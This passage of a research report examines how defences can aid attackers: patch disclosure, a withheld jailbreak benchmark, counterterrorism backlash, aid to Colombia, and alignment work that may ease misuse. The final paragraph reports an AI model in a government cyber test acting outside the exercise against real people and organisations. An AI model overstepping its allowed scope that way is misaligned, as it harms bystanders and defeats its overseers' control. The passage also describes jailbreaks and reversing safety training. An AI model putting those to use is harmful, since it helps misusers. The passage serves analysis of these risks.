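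Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. In the formula, these attackers have a low h and a high u. Who benefits also depends on the form of publication. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled attackers, computer code helps less skilled ones, and a fully trained AI model helps those who couldn't afford to train their own.

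Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers deciding whether to withhold a result should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the argument, common among researchers, that withholding is pointless because somebody else will soon publish the result. Their advice is good for setting a norm, since if every group expects the others to publish, all of them will. It is less convincing for a single researcher who knows that a rival's paper is about to appear, because h will soon be high whatever that researcher does.

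They wrote partly in response to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model. OpenAI at first withheld the full version in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics, borrowing arguments from computer security, expected malicious users to build such models anyway and thought defenders needed access to prepare. Two master's students released their own version to show how easily others could reproduce the model.

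Shevlane and Dafoe reply that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to fix than software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop recognizing one another by voice. Automatic detectors may help, but attackers can adapt to them, and screening every call would be expensive and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, leaving aside its other benefits to science and the economy.

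### Security fixes that reveal the flaw

The condition on f also explains why researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. On the day of publication, nobody has installed a fix, so f is zero and any attacker who learns from the publication adds to the harm. Waiting for the fix only partly solves the problem, because attackers can study the fix and target users who delay installing it, as in the model by Landolt and colleagues.

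Attackers seem to be exploiting this delay more often. In the news article *Google*, Greig (2026) reports findings by Google's Threat Intelligence Group that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total. Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers rapidly exploiting high-risk flaws, not to a surge in zero-days. They also found that hackers are getting better at using AI to examine fixes. One analyst suggested that attackers may find this easier than using AI to discover new flaws.

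Many users install updates too slowly to escape such attacks. Most British businesses in the survey that Murphy and Stone cite had no policy of installing updates within two weeks, so an attacker who needed two weeks to make use of a fix would probably still find plenty of targets.

AI has also increased the number of known flaws to fix. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credits AI-assisted searching for most of them. Loupia adds that attackers are exploiting flaws faster. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a slightly lower count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, and reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

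Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, doubling the number of flaws doubles the number exploited, from roughly 700 to 1,400 (this report's arithmetic). Google's figure for exploited flaws is far smaller than VulnCheck's, evidently because they count differently, but both sets of figures point to an increase.

The low share does mean defenders can concentrate on a small part of the list. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to prioritize by evidence of exploitation, the exposure of their own systems and the likely damage to the business, instead of relying on severity scores. A modest f can satisfy the condition above if it covers the flaws that attackers use.

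So far, AI appears to have helped people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher drew this conclusion in July. Attackers have exploited 1% of the flaws found by AI, slightly below the 1.4% for all flaws. But AI may find flaws that are less useful to attackers than those human researchers find, and attackers have had less time to exploit recent discoveries.

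The amount of attack code on public websites is a poor guide to the danger. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. AI has increased the volume, but fakes are now common. When VulnCheck rejects an entry, it is usually because the entry contains no attack code.

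Finding software flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found in other organizations' software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, a November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine article, reports a critical review in which VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of these have a recorded fix.

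A report to a maintainer doesn't by itself help an attacker. But the longer a flaw stays open, the more likely it is that an attacker with similar tools will find it too, which raises h. That risk strengthens the case for publication only if publication would get the flaw fixed. An overworked maintainer with hundreds of reports may not fix them faster just because they are public.

These counts don't clearly show how much harm the disclosures caused. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, the number of recorded flaws has grown partly because more organizations can now register them. For this reason, the site doesn't calculate the share of recorded flaws that were exploited, which is what VulnCheck's 1.4% measures. Zero Day Clock also dates each exploited flaw from its first appearance in a catalogue rather than from the first attack, so its dates can't show whether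 attackers learned of a flaw from its fix or already knew about it.

Even exact dates would not show whether a fix caused the attacks that followed it. The attackers may have been people who would have found the flaw a month later without the fix, and software makers tend to rush out fixes when they suspect that attacks have begun. A better test would compare flaws that differ only in how much their fixes revealed, and count attacks on users who had not installed the fix. The present evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that fixes give attackers useful information and that AI is making this information easier to extract.

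### What a safety benchmark should reveal

People who test AI systems for weaknesses face the same choice as people who find software flaws, but the weaknesses they find may have no fix. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The benchmark, from a consortium that develops shared tests for AI, covers eight models and eleven kinds of harm, such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11% with ordinary harmful requests to almost 19% with jailbreaks.

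All eight models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A developer can release a safer version but can't repair the copies that people already have. For these copies f is close to zero, so even a little help to attackers could outweigh the benefit of publication.

MLCommons therefore publishes some of its material, withholds some from the public and lets approved reviewers see the rest of the evidence.

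| Material | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and its loss of safety under attack | Everyone |
| Results for each kind of harm and each broad category of attack, averaged across models | Everyone |
| Scoring rules and measured error rates | Everyone |
| Each model's results for each kind of harm or category of attack | Authorized auditors and researchers |
| Attack prompts, code and the models' responses | Authorized auditors and researchers |

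Averaging across models has an effect similar to Powell's pooling. A reader learns that models in general become less safe under attack, but not which model is weakest against which kind of request. The drawback is that a company choosing a model can't learn this either.

Maple and colleagues took their jailbreaks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions rather than inventing new ones. Determined attackers could therefore collect many of the same techniques, which makes h fairly high for any one technique. Learning which technique works best on which model would take them longer, but they could see this immediately if they had the benchmark's full results.

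Secrecy also protects the benchmark. If developers could see the prompts, they could train their models to pass the test without making them safer in general. Other benchmarks are more open despite this risk, so that their results can be reproduced. JailbreakBench, for example, requires people who submit attacks to make them public. MLCommons instead relies on outside reviewers, and so far one member organization has examined its attack code.

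Maple and colleagues treat every release of results as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. They ask how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the content has a lawful use, and whether attackers lack information or physical materials. Information matters most for indiscriminate weapons, since specialized knowledge is one of the main obstacles to building them.

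The same process can also favor more openness. Child-safety experts advised that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help the organizations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to publish them in later versions. For now it withholds every model's results on individual harms, partly because its automated judge makes too many errors and the test uses only 24 basic prompts for each harm. It plans to publish these results once it can give margins of error, but for indiscriminate weapons it expects to publish only ever averages across all the models.

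## Defense that arms the attacker or brings it recruits

Leaked information helps an attacker use its existing strength better. A defender's use of force can add to that strength, either by angering people into joining the attacker or by letting the attacker get weapons. Most of the models and evidence on these two effects come from research on terrorism and civil war.

Researchers on terrorism distinguish defensive measures that protect a target, such as guards, metal detectors and embassy walls, from proactive measures against the group that might attack it, such as raids, arrests and the killing of leaders. Defensive spending here includes both.

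### Guarding targets and raiding camps

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, put guards and raids into one two-stage model. A terrorist group lives in country B and attacks both B and country A. The two governments choose their measures first, without coordinating. The group then splits its resources so that one more unit would achieve as much in one country as in the other. The amount of terrorism in each country is

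T = γ(e) · f(l)

Here l is the group's effort against that country, and f converts that effort into attacks, with diminishing returns. The country's spending on guards, e, lowers γ from its starting value of 1. A raid by either country reduces the group's total resources.

The table applies the model to a group that has 100 units of resources and values attacks on the two countries equally, with f as the square root function. The calculations are this report's own.

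| Measure | Terrorism in A | Terrorism in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Guards in A halve γ there | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| A raid destroys half the group's resources | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The same raid, but angry recruits bring the group 60 units | 7.4 | 7.4 |

A's guards push some attacks into B. This is displacement and not a leak, because total terrorism falls from 14.1 to 11.2 and the group would have preferred A to burn the money rather than spend it on guards. Displacement can still do harm. After American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, aircraft hijackings fell sharply, but other hostage-taking rose over the next three years. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties.

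A raid protects both countries, so each has a reason to leave the raiding to the other. In the extreme case, one country does all the raiding. But when one country hires more guards, its neighbor has a reason to do the same.

The published model contains no backlash, though Bandyopadhyay and Sandler say a small adjustment could add it. The last row of the table adds it in the simplest way, with a raid that destroys 50 units and attracts 60. Both countries end up worse off than if nobody had raided, and the country that stayed out suffers as much as the one that raided.

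### Harsh measures and spectacular attacks

*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Rosendorff and Sandler, 2004) presents the best-known model of backlash. The government first decides how aggressively to act. Its action weakens the terrorists but also creates grievances, which bring them recruits. The terrorists then choose between a normal attack and a spectacular one.

A government that greatly fears terrorism, or can act against it cheaply, will tend to act aggressively. Aggressive action can win the terrorists more supporters and so lead to a spectacular attack, possibly the kind the government was trying to prevent. A government that foresees this recruitment will hold back somewhat.

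A simple formula for the group's membership shows when harsher action raises expected harm (this report's own working, with invented numbers). Suppose the group starts with N members, each unit of action removes a constant share of the original membership that remains, and each unit also creates σ recruits:

members = N · exp(−kd) + σd

More action enlarges the group once σ exceeds kN · exp(−kd), the number of members the next unit of action would remove. With N = 40, k = 0.2 and σ = 2, membership falls from 40 to about 24 at d = 7. It then grows, because few original members are left to catch while each operation angers as many people as the last. Membership is back to 40 near d = 20 and reaches 50 near d = 25.

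If 50 members are enough for a spectacular attack, the harm jumps when the group reaches that size. A government watching only ordinary attacks would see them gradually worsen from d = 7 onward and might well respond with more force. Average recruitment per operation is also a poor guide to the danger, because the last few recruits who bring the group to 50 may matter far more than the others.

Rosendorff and Sandler add that terrorists may carry out their spectacular attacks abroad, where targets are less well defended. A government that ignores harm to other countries will then use more force than is best for the world. In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model, countries raid too little when there is no backlash, because they ignore the benefit to others. International coordination could therefore mean more raids or fewer, depending on how many people the raids anger.

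### Who joins the group

In practice, the rate of recruitment varies. In *Voluntary participation in a terror group and counterterrorism policy*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2022) derive recruitment from individual choices. The government first sets its levels of protection and force. Sympathizers then decide whether to join, and members divide their time between paid work and terrorism. Members spend more time on terrorism if they are more radicalized and less if their wage is higher. Force raises the chance of capture, which removes some members and deters the least committed sympathizers from joining.

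To include backlash, they let each unit of force, E, raise the population's radicalization, k, by b. Total terrorist effort, R, then changes with one more unit of force by

R_E + b · R_k

The first term, the effect of capture and deterrence, is negative, and the second, the effect of greater radicalization, is positive. So more force raises terrorist effort when b · R_k is larger than the absolute value of R_E.

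This report calculated the example in the table from the paper's equations. The example has 1,000 sympathizers, whose commitment is spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and total effort is measured in full-time terrorists.

| Situation | Active members | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of capture | 525 | 178 |
| 20% chance of capture, no backlash | 300 | 129 |
| 20% chance of capture, every sympathizer 25% more committed | 400 | 233 |

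In the last row, the group has lost almost a quarter of its active members but does more than before, because the remaining members give it more of their time. An intelligence service that counted only members would report success. The break-even point is a rise in commitment of about 12%.

When defense angers people into volunteering for the attacker, the effect is more like the capture of a rifle factory than the capture of rifles, because the volunteers make every further hour of work easier for the attacker to obtain.

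Guards have an advantage over force because they protect targets without the civilian casualties that radicalize people. In the 2022 model, however, the case for force can be stronger where people are already radicalized than in a calmer region, if each further increase in radicalization adds less to terrorist effort than the one before. Force then provokes less backlash.

In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model, a government that knows b never uses so much force that the next unit would increase terrorism. Force costs money, so the government stops while the next unit would still reduce terrorism by just enough to cover its price. A government that goes further must have misjudged the backlash, have some other aim or be gambling.

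### What attacks after a crackdown reveal

In April 1986, American aircraft bombed the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi's compound after a bombing in Berlin that the United States blamed on Libya. Britain had let the aircraft use its bases. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a 1993 study by Enders and Sandler which found that attacks on American and British interests rose sharply in the three months after the raid. Attacks returned to their earlier average in about a year. A 1994 study by Brophy-Baermann and Conybeare found a similar pattern after Israeli raids on Palestinian groups.

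The jump in attacks is good evidence that retaliation provoked a response, but it isn't direct evidence of recruitment. Three months is little time to recruit and train people, so existing groups and their sponsors probably account for much of the increase. New recruits may take longer to have an effect. In a two-period model by Jacobson and Kaplan, which Bandyopadhyay and Sandler summarize, strikes on terrorists reduce attacks at first but increase recruitment for later ones, so a government that judged its strikes after the first period would see only the benefit.

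More terrorism after a crackdown can mean that the crackdown is working. In the model from Bueno de Mesquita's *Rebel Tactics* (2013), a moderately successful campaign against rebels reduces their public support. Their leaders can no longer sustain conventional warfare, so they turn to terrorism and guerrilla attacks. A more successful campaign may make them give up. *Rebel Tactics* gives the 2010 suicide bombings in the Moscow subway as a possible example, since they followed Russian successes against rebels in Chechnya.

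The two explanations predict opposite trends in membership, but counts of attacks can't distinguish them. Under backlash, the group attacks more because it has more support, whereas in *Rebel Tactics* it changes its methods because it has less. Records of recruitment, desertion and public support could distinguish the two, though armed groups have strong reasons to keep such records secret.

### Why a government might knowingly overreact

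Some groups attack hoping to provoke a massive response that will win them supporters. Spaniel (2019), in *Rational Overreaction to Terrorism*, asks why a government would respond that way. In Spaniel's model, the government doesn't know whether the group's audience sympathizes with its cause. Weak groups sometimes attack to look strong, and the government sometimes responds with a large operation to check the bluff, although it knows it may be overreacting.

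In an example with invented payoffs, one group in five is strong and has a sympathetic audience that a large operation would mobilize. Strong groups always attack. The other groups are weak, and a large operation would crush them.

| Group that attacked | Government's loss after a small operation | Government's loss after a large operation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 100 |
| Weak | 50 | 20 |

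A weak group gains 10 if its attack meets a small operation, loses 30 if it meets a large one, and gets nothing by staying quiet.

If the government promised never to launch a large operation, every weak group would attack, and only one attacker in five would be strong. The government's average loss would then be 36 with a large operation and 52 with a small one, so it would want to break its promise. If it always launched large operations instead, only strong groups would attack, and every operation would backfire.

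In equilibrium, weak groups attack a third of the time and the government launches a large operation after a quarter of all attacks. In three in seven of these operations, the opponent is strong and the operation helps it. The government knows these odds beforehand and accepts them because a policy of restraint would lead to more bluffing.

Making large operations more effective raises the chance of regret. If a large operation cut the loss from a weak group to 10 instead of 20, the government would accept a 50% chance that its opponent was strong. This fits Spaniel's finding that governments are most likely to regret overreacting when they are wealthy and their large operations work well. Spaniel warns that this pattern might give observers the false impression that such countries are the easiest to provoke successfully, when it actually reflects which governments choose to take the gamble.

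Some evidence suggests that armed groups anticipate how governments will respond to their attacks. Carter's *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks* (2012) examines attacks in Western Europe from 1950 to 2004 and finds that groups used guerrilla attacks to provoke forceful responses and terrorist attacks to avoid them. Groups also tried to avoid responses that would badly damage them and to provoke ones that would mainly hurt civilians. If so, the attacker partly chooses its own leak rate by choosing which kind of force to provoke. The result also counts against assuming that every terrorist attack is meant to provoke a forceful response.

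A government also can't avoid the problem by always responding with restraint, because restraint helps attackers who want it to withdraw. Kydd and Walter argue that terrorism often succeeds by making governments withdraw, as the United States did from Lebanon after the 1983 attack on its Marine barracks in Beirut.

### American military aid in Colombia

Even when no one is angry, an armed group can capture weapons, buy them from corrupt soldiers or receive them from officers who share its aims. Dube and Naidu (2015), in *Bases, Bullets, and Ballots*, look for such diversion in Colombia between 1988 and 2005, when the United States provided nearly $5 billion in military aid. The aid's stated purpose was to help the government fight drug production and left-wing guerrillas.

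The war also involved right-wing paramilitaries, private armies that drug cartels and rural landowners had set up to fight the guerrillas. They were illegal for most of the period, but many army officers cooperated with them. Human rights organizations documented soldiers giving the paramilitaries weapons, transport, training and lists of suspected guerrilla sympathizers. Sometimes the army blocked the roads while paramilitaries carried out a massacre.

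The United States gave its aid to particular brigades, each based in one municipality, but nobody published how much each base received. Dube and Naidu therefore compare 32 municipalities that had long-standing bases with about 900 that had none, and ask whether the gap in violence widened in years when total American aid was higher. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between municipalities and of national changes that affect all of them equally. The data cover more than 21,000 events, which researchers collected from newspapers and from Catholic priests in remote areas.

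Washington might have sent more aid because fighting near the bases was getting worse, in which case the aid would appear to cause attacks that had in fact prompted it. To address this, Dube and Naidu use American military aid to countries outside Latin America as an instrument, a variable that moves with aid to Colombia but has no other connection with violence near its bases. Aid to those countries rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, for reasons unrelated to violence in Colombian towns.

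The table shows the effect of doubling American aid, calculated for this report from their estimates. The figures are extra attacks per year in a municipality with a base, compared with one without a base.

| Attacks by | Simple comparison | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Paramilitaries | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| Government forces | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Guerrillas | −0.05, not statistically significant | −0.19, not statistically significant |

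An extra 0.10 attacks a year is one more attack every ten years. The average municipality had only about 0.10 paramilitary attacks a year, so the increase from doubling the aid was about as large as the average itself, or twice as large by the second estimate.

Dube and Naidu report that paramilitary attacks rose 1.5% for every 1% rise in aid, or 3% when they use the instrument. Aid grew by an average of 92% a year, from which they infer a 138% rise in attacks. That figure is too high, because their equation uses the logarithm of aid and implies a rise of about 95%. These percentages are relative to the average for all municipalities. Municipalities with bases were already more violent, so the increase was smaller relative to their usual level.

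### Did the army share its resources?

Aid could have increased paramilitary attacks without any diversion. A better-equipped army might have driven out the guerrillas and left the paramilitaries free to move in. Guerrilla attacks near the bases should then have fallen, but Dube and Naidu find no significant fall. The paramilitaries might also have followed the army into battle as a rearguard, holding the territory it took. In that case, the effect of aid should vanish once they control for the number of government attacks, but the coefficient shrinks only slightly, from 0.150 to 0.129.

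Killings around elections support the same conclusion. Paramilitaries murdered civilians to influence votes, and in election years aid increased homicides by paramilitaries near the bases, though the effect was significant only where political competition was strong. Homicides by guerrillas didn't change. The army had no orders to kill voters, so a joint military campaign is an unlikely explanation. Assassinations of politicians and community leaders fit the pattern less well, since aid reduced them overall, though by less in election years.

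The evidence for diversion is therefore indirect but fairly strong. The weakest part is the apparent lack of a fall in guerrilla attacks. In the instrumental-variable estimate, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of doubling aid runs from 0.53 fewer guerrilla attacks a year to 0.15 more (calculated here from the published standard error). That range includes a large reduction, so the study doesn't rule out that aid weakened the guerrillas.

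### Objections to the comparison

Bases tend to be in larger towns, and the government might build them where it expects trouble. So Dube and Naidu exclude bases built during the period and control for earlier violence, town size, terrain, oil and coca (the crop used to make cocaine). They also use the steepness of the land to predict where bases are, because an army can't build one on a mountainside. The effect on paramilitary attacks remains after these checks, and no single base accounts for it.

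Timing is a harder problem. The instrument has only 18 values, one per year, and much of its movement comes after 2001. Anything else that changed in Colombia around then and affected towns with bases differently from other towns could produce the same pattern. For example, President Álvaro Uribe took office in 2002 and put more resources into fighting the guerrillas.

Dube and Naidu reply by allowing towns with bases to follow their own trend and to shift to a new level after 2001. The estimate with the instrument falls only slightly, from 0.315 to 0.295, but it becomes less precise and just misses significance at the usual 5% level, although they describe the effect as significant throughout. When they allow for each president separately, the simple estimate drops to 0.055 and is no longer significant, while the estimate with the instrument rises to 0.514. They argue that the simple estimate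 drops because much of the variation in aid came from each president's relations with Washington. That is plausible, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on the instrument.

### A leak to a third party

In the terms of the earlier models, the attacker in Colombia was the guerrillas, and nothing in the results suggests that they gained from the aid meant to stop them. The paramilitaries, who were the army's unofficial allies, did gain from it. An officer who cared only about defeating the guerrillas might have considered sharing weapons with the paramilitaries a good use of the aid.

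Like the guerrillas, the paramilitaries threatened both Colombian civilians and the United States. They massacred villagers and traded in cocaine, and the US government listed them as terrorists. Net risk therefore includes harm from both armed groups, and aid lowers it only if it prevents more harm from guerrillas than it adds from paramilitaries. The central instrumental-variable estimates nearly cancel, with 0.22 more paramilitary attacks and 0.19 fewer guerrilla attacks. The guerrilla estimate is so uncertain that total attacks could have risen or fallen substantially, and attacks also differ in how many people they kill.

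These figures don't provide a leak rate either. Dube and Naidu measure attacks, not the share of the aid that reached the paramilitaries, and a small amount of the right help can make many attacks possible. The rise in attacks is still evidence about the kind of help they received. In the ratio-form model, a rich attacker that receives ordinary equipment spends less of its own money and becomes no more dangerous. The paramilitaries had income from drugs and extortion, yet their attacks increased. Either they were short of money, or the army gave them things they couldn't easily buy, such as military intelligence and safe passage.

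Dube and Naidu find no effect of aid on coca growing near the bases, and the army carried out fewer anti-drug operations there when aid rose. They suggest that the army shifted the resources to fighting guerrillas. This was a waste from the donor's point of view, but the resources stayed inside the army and armed nobody new.

Other kinds of aid may also promote conflict. Dube and Naidu cite work that found this effect, by Crost, Felter and Johnston for development aid and by Nunn and Qian for food aid. This work supports the general concern about aid, but not the specific claim that aid promotes conflict through an army's weapons stores.

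To keep aid from reaching attackers, the US Congress required from 1997 that Colombian brigades be checked for human rights abuses before they could receive it. According to Dube and Naidu, the armed forces largely evaded the rule, for instance by moving accused soldiers between brigades or forming new brigades that could pass. The largest aid package, Plan Colombia in 2000, was exempt.

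## When alignment work makes misuse easier

American aid to the Colombian army seems to have strengthened an armed group that the US government did not mean to help. Some researchers expect AI alignment work to help attackers in a similar way. The defender here is a company that develops an AI system, acting for the people the system could harm. Its alignment work protects them from the system itself, which might pursue goals that nobody intended. The attacker is a separate party, a person who wants to use the system to commit fraud, say, or break into a computer network.

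Alignment work gives the attacker a system that is easier to direct. A system that ignores half its instructions is of little use to a criminal, and a company that fixes this for its honest customers fixes it for the criminal too. As before, the test for a leak is whether the attacker ends up better placed than if the company had spent the money to no effect. The right comparison is therefore with the same system without the alignment work, not with a perfectly safe system.

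Much of the disagreement about whether alignment helps attackers comes from writers having different groups in mind when they call a system "aligned". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a system as misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. These groups want different things. If a user is a fraudster, a system that refuses to help with the fraud is aligned with society but misaligned with that user.

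### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, argue that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for others to turn the model toward opposing values. They reason that knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad, so training a model to be harmless, for example, also teaches it more clearly what counts as harmful. Once the model separates the two cleanly, someone might be able to reverse its behavior in that respect without changing its other abilities.

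The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Better alignment makes a model separate good behavior from bad more cleanly.
2. The cleaner the separation, the easier it is to switch the model from good to bad without damaging its other abilities.
3. Some people want to do this and have enough access to try.
4. Therefore, better alignment makes it easier for these people to turn a model to bad ends.

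Few would dispute that such people exist. The claim that alignment produces a cleaner separation is partly conceptual, since nobody can reliably avoid harm without some idea of what harm is. But the claim that this separation makes a model easier to switch is empirical, and the conclusion depends on it. A cleaner separation might instead make a model harder to switch by helping it detect the attempt.

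Alignment training might also contribute little to the separation. A model trained on much of the internet learns a lot about bad behavior before its developers start to align it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions about obvious forms of misalignment. With ordinary instructions to be a helpful and honest assistant, the model chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time. When the researchers asked what a misaligned AI would choose, it picked that answer 99% of the time.

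GPT-5.2, a well-aligned model, can tell good answers from bad ones almost perfectly on easy questions. The test was meant to check that the questions were clear. It didn't compare GPT-5.2 with a less aligned version of itself, so it can't show that alignment produced this ability. Naming the bad answer on request is also very different from acting on it.

Some evidence suggests that people can make an aligned model harmful by reversing its safety training. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this to several open models and found that models with stronger alignment could be more harmful once reversed.

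In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column published in March 2025 in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, West and Aydin argue that developers are in a bind. Outsiders can exploit any tendency to misbehave that remains in a model, but removing it sharpens the model's sense of good and bad, which makes the model easier to turn toward harm. West and Aydin don't estimate the size of this effect, and they ask other researchers to formalize and investigate the paradox. The size matters a great deal, because if alignment makes a model slightly easier to turn but far less harmful in everyone else's hands, the paradox is real but gives developers no reason to do less alignment work.

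The paradox concerns alignment that developers add after a model has acquired most of its skills. As a remedy, West and Aydin later joined three colleagues in proposing that developers build values into the training text from the beginning, for instance by presenting facts as the experiences of a single narrator who learns about right and wrong (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025, *From Model Training to Model Raising*). They expect this to make a model's knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate. If they are right, an attacker would struggle to reverse the values while keeping the skills.

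They report no experiments, so this is a hope. They also acknowledge drawbacks. A company would have to commit to a set of values before training, and some customers may prefer a neutral model they can adapt to many purposes.

### An obedient system in the wrong hands

An attacker may not need to turn a model against its training, as people do in the paradox, because a system that does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this possibility for artificial general intelligence, hypothetical AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people. Such a system might try to take power from humanity if it had goals its designers didn't intend, since power is useful for almost any goal. But if it had the intended goals, whoever controlled it could use it to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum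 and Dung think current systems may present the same tradeoff with lower stakes.

In a 2023 paper, Simon Friederich argued that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned system tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whose goals the system follows. If it follows the goals of one group, members of that group can use it against everyone else. But if the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, there is nobody outside it to harm, and misuse no longer follows from the definition.

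They add that alignment comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power and too unreliable for elaborate misuse. It might also pose both dangers, if it is too unreliable to control but obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic request.

A system's goals can be fixed or flexible. A system that keeps the goals people first gave it is harder for a later owner to redirect, but it becomes misaligned if people change their minds. One that always follows people's current goals avoids this problem but allows longer and more sophisticated misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that whether alignment makes misuse easier depends on what particular alignment techniques do in practice, and can't be settled by definition.

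### Failing to prevent misuse and facilitating it

Users regularly get AI models to produce material that the developers trained them to refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that this isn't enough to show that alignment increases misuse. A technique that people can get around fails to prevent misuse, but it facilitates misuse only if it makes misuse more likely than it would have been otherwise.

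In the frontier town, a weak gate fails to stop a raid, while the paved road helps the raiders. Only the road is a leak, because buying a weak gate leaves the town no less safe than burning the money would. Reports of people defeating a model's safeguards are likewise evidence that the safeguards are weak. A critic of alignment who relies on these reports has not yet shown that alignment work helps attackers.

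Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment work can make misuse easier. Companies use human and AI feedback to train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness works against misuse, but training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model a better assistant to everyone, including people who want dangerous information. They argue that a model without enough of this training would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to be harmless.

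Alignment methods can also help an attacker, because anyone with enough access to retrain a model can use them to give it different goals. This could be a thief who stole the model or a government that took control of the company that developed it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the researchers who introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from another AI model, acknowledged in 2022 that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

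These arguments are plausible, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't measure either effect, and they call the matter speculative. They don't recommend abandoning alignment, since techniques that increase the danger from misuse may still be worth using if they reduce the danger from misalignment by more.

### When more alignment lowers total risk

That comparison can be written as a formula. Let M(d) be the expected harm from misalignment after d units of alignment work, and U(d) the expected harm from misuse. Total risk is

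R(d) = M(d) + U(d)

One more unit of alignment work lowers the total if it reduces misalignment harm by more than it increases misuse harm:

−M′(d) > U′(d)

M′ and U′ are the changes in M and U from one more unit of alignment. This working and the calculations that follow are this report's own. The condition is the same as the net-risk condition, except that the protection works against one party and the leak helps another. If more alignment leaves misuse unchanged or reduces it, any fall in misalignment harm is a net gain.

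Suppose each unit of work removes a constant share of the remaining misalignment harm and adds a constant amount to the harm that misusers could do:

R(d) = m · exp(−kd) + (1 − r)(u + gd)

In this formula, m is the misalignment harm without any alignment work, and k sets how quickly the work reduces it. Misusers could do harm u with the unaligned system, and each unit of work raises this by g, which equals the leak rate σ times the harm from one unit of attacking strength. Refusals and other safeguards prevent a share r of misuse harm. More alignment then lowers total risk as long as

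k · m · exp(−kd) > (1 − r)g

The table uses m = 100, k = 0.2, u = 20 and g = 2.

| Alignment work | Misalignment harm | Misuse harm, no safeguards | Total, no safeguards | Total if safeguards stop half of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 120 | 110 |
| 5 | 37 | 30 | 67 | 52 |
| 11.5 | 10 | 43 | 53 | 32 |
| 15 | 5 | 50 | 55 | 30 |
| 20 | 2 | 60 | 62 | 32 |

Without safeguards against misuse, total risk is lowest at about d = 11.5. Further alignment work raises it, because little misalignment is left to remove while misuse keeps growing. But even at d = 20, when misuse harm has tripled, total risk is only about half of what it was without any alignment work. The first unit of work would do more harm than good only if it added more than about 18 to misuse harm, nine times the amount assumed here. Safeguards that stop half of the misuse raise the best amount of alignment work to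 about d = 15.

A technique that fails to prevent misuse leaves r low, while one that makes misuse easier raises g. Some alignment work also helps prevent misuse, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests as part of aligning them. In that case r rises with d, and misuse harm falls if each unit of work cuts the share of misuse that gets through by a larger percentage than it raises the harm misusers could do. In the example, the first unit raises the harm misusers could do by 10%, from 20 to 22. If it also cuts the share that gets through by 20%, misuse harm drops by 12% and the tradeoff disappears.

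Nobody knows the real values, but the misalignment term isn't zero for existing systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off, so the rate doesn't apply to everyday use.

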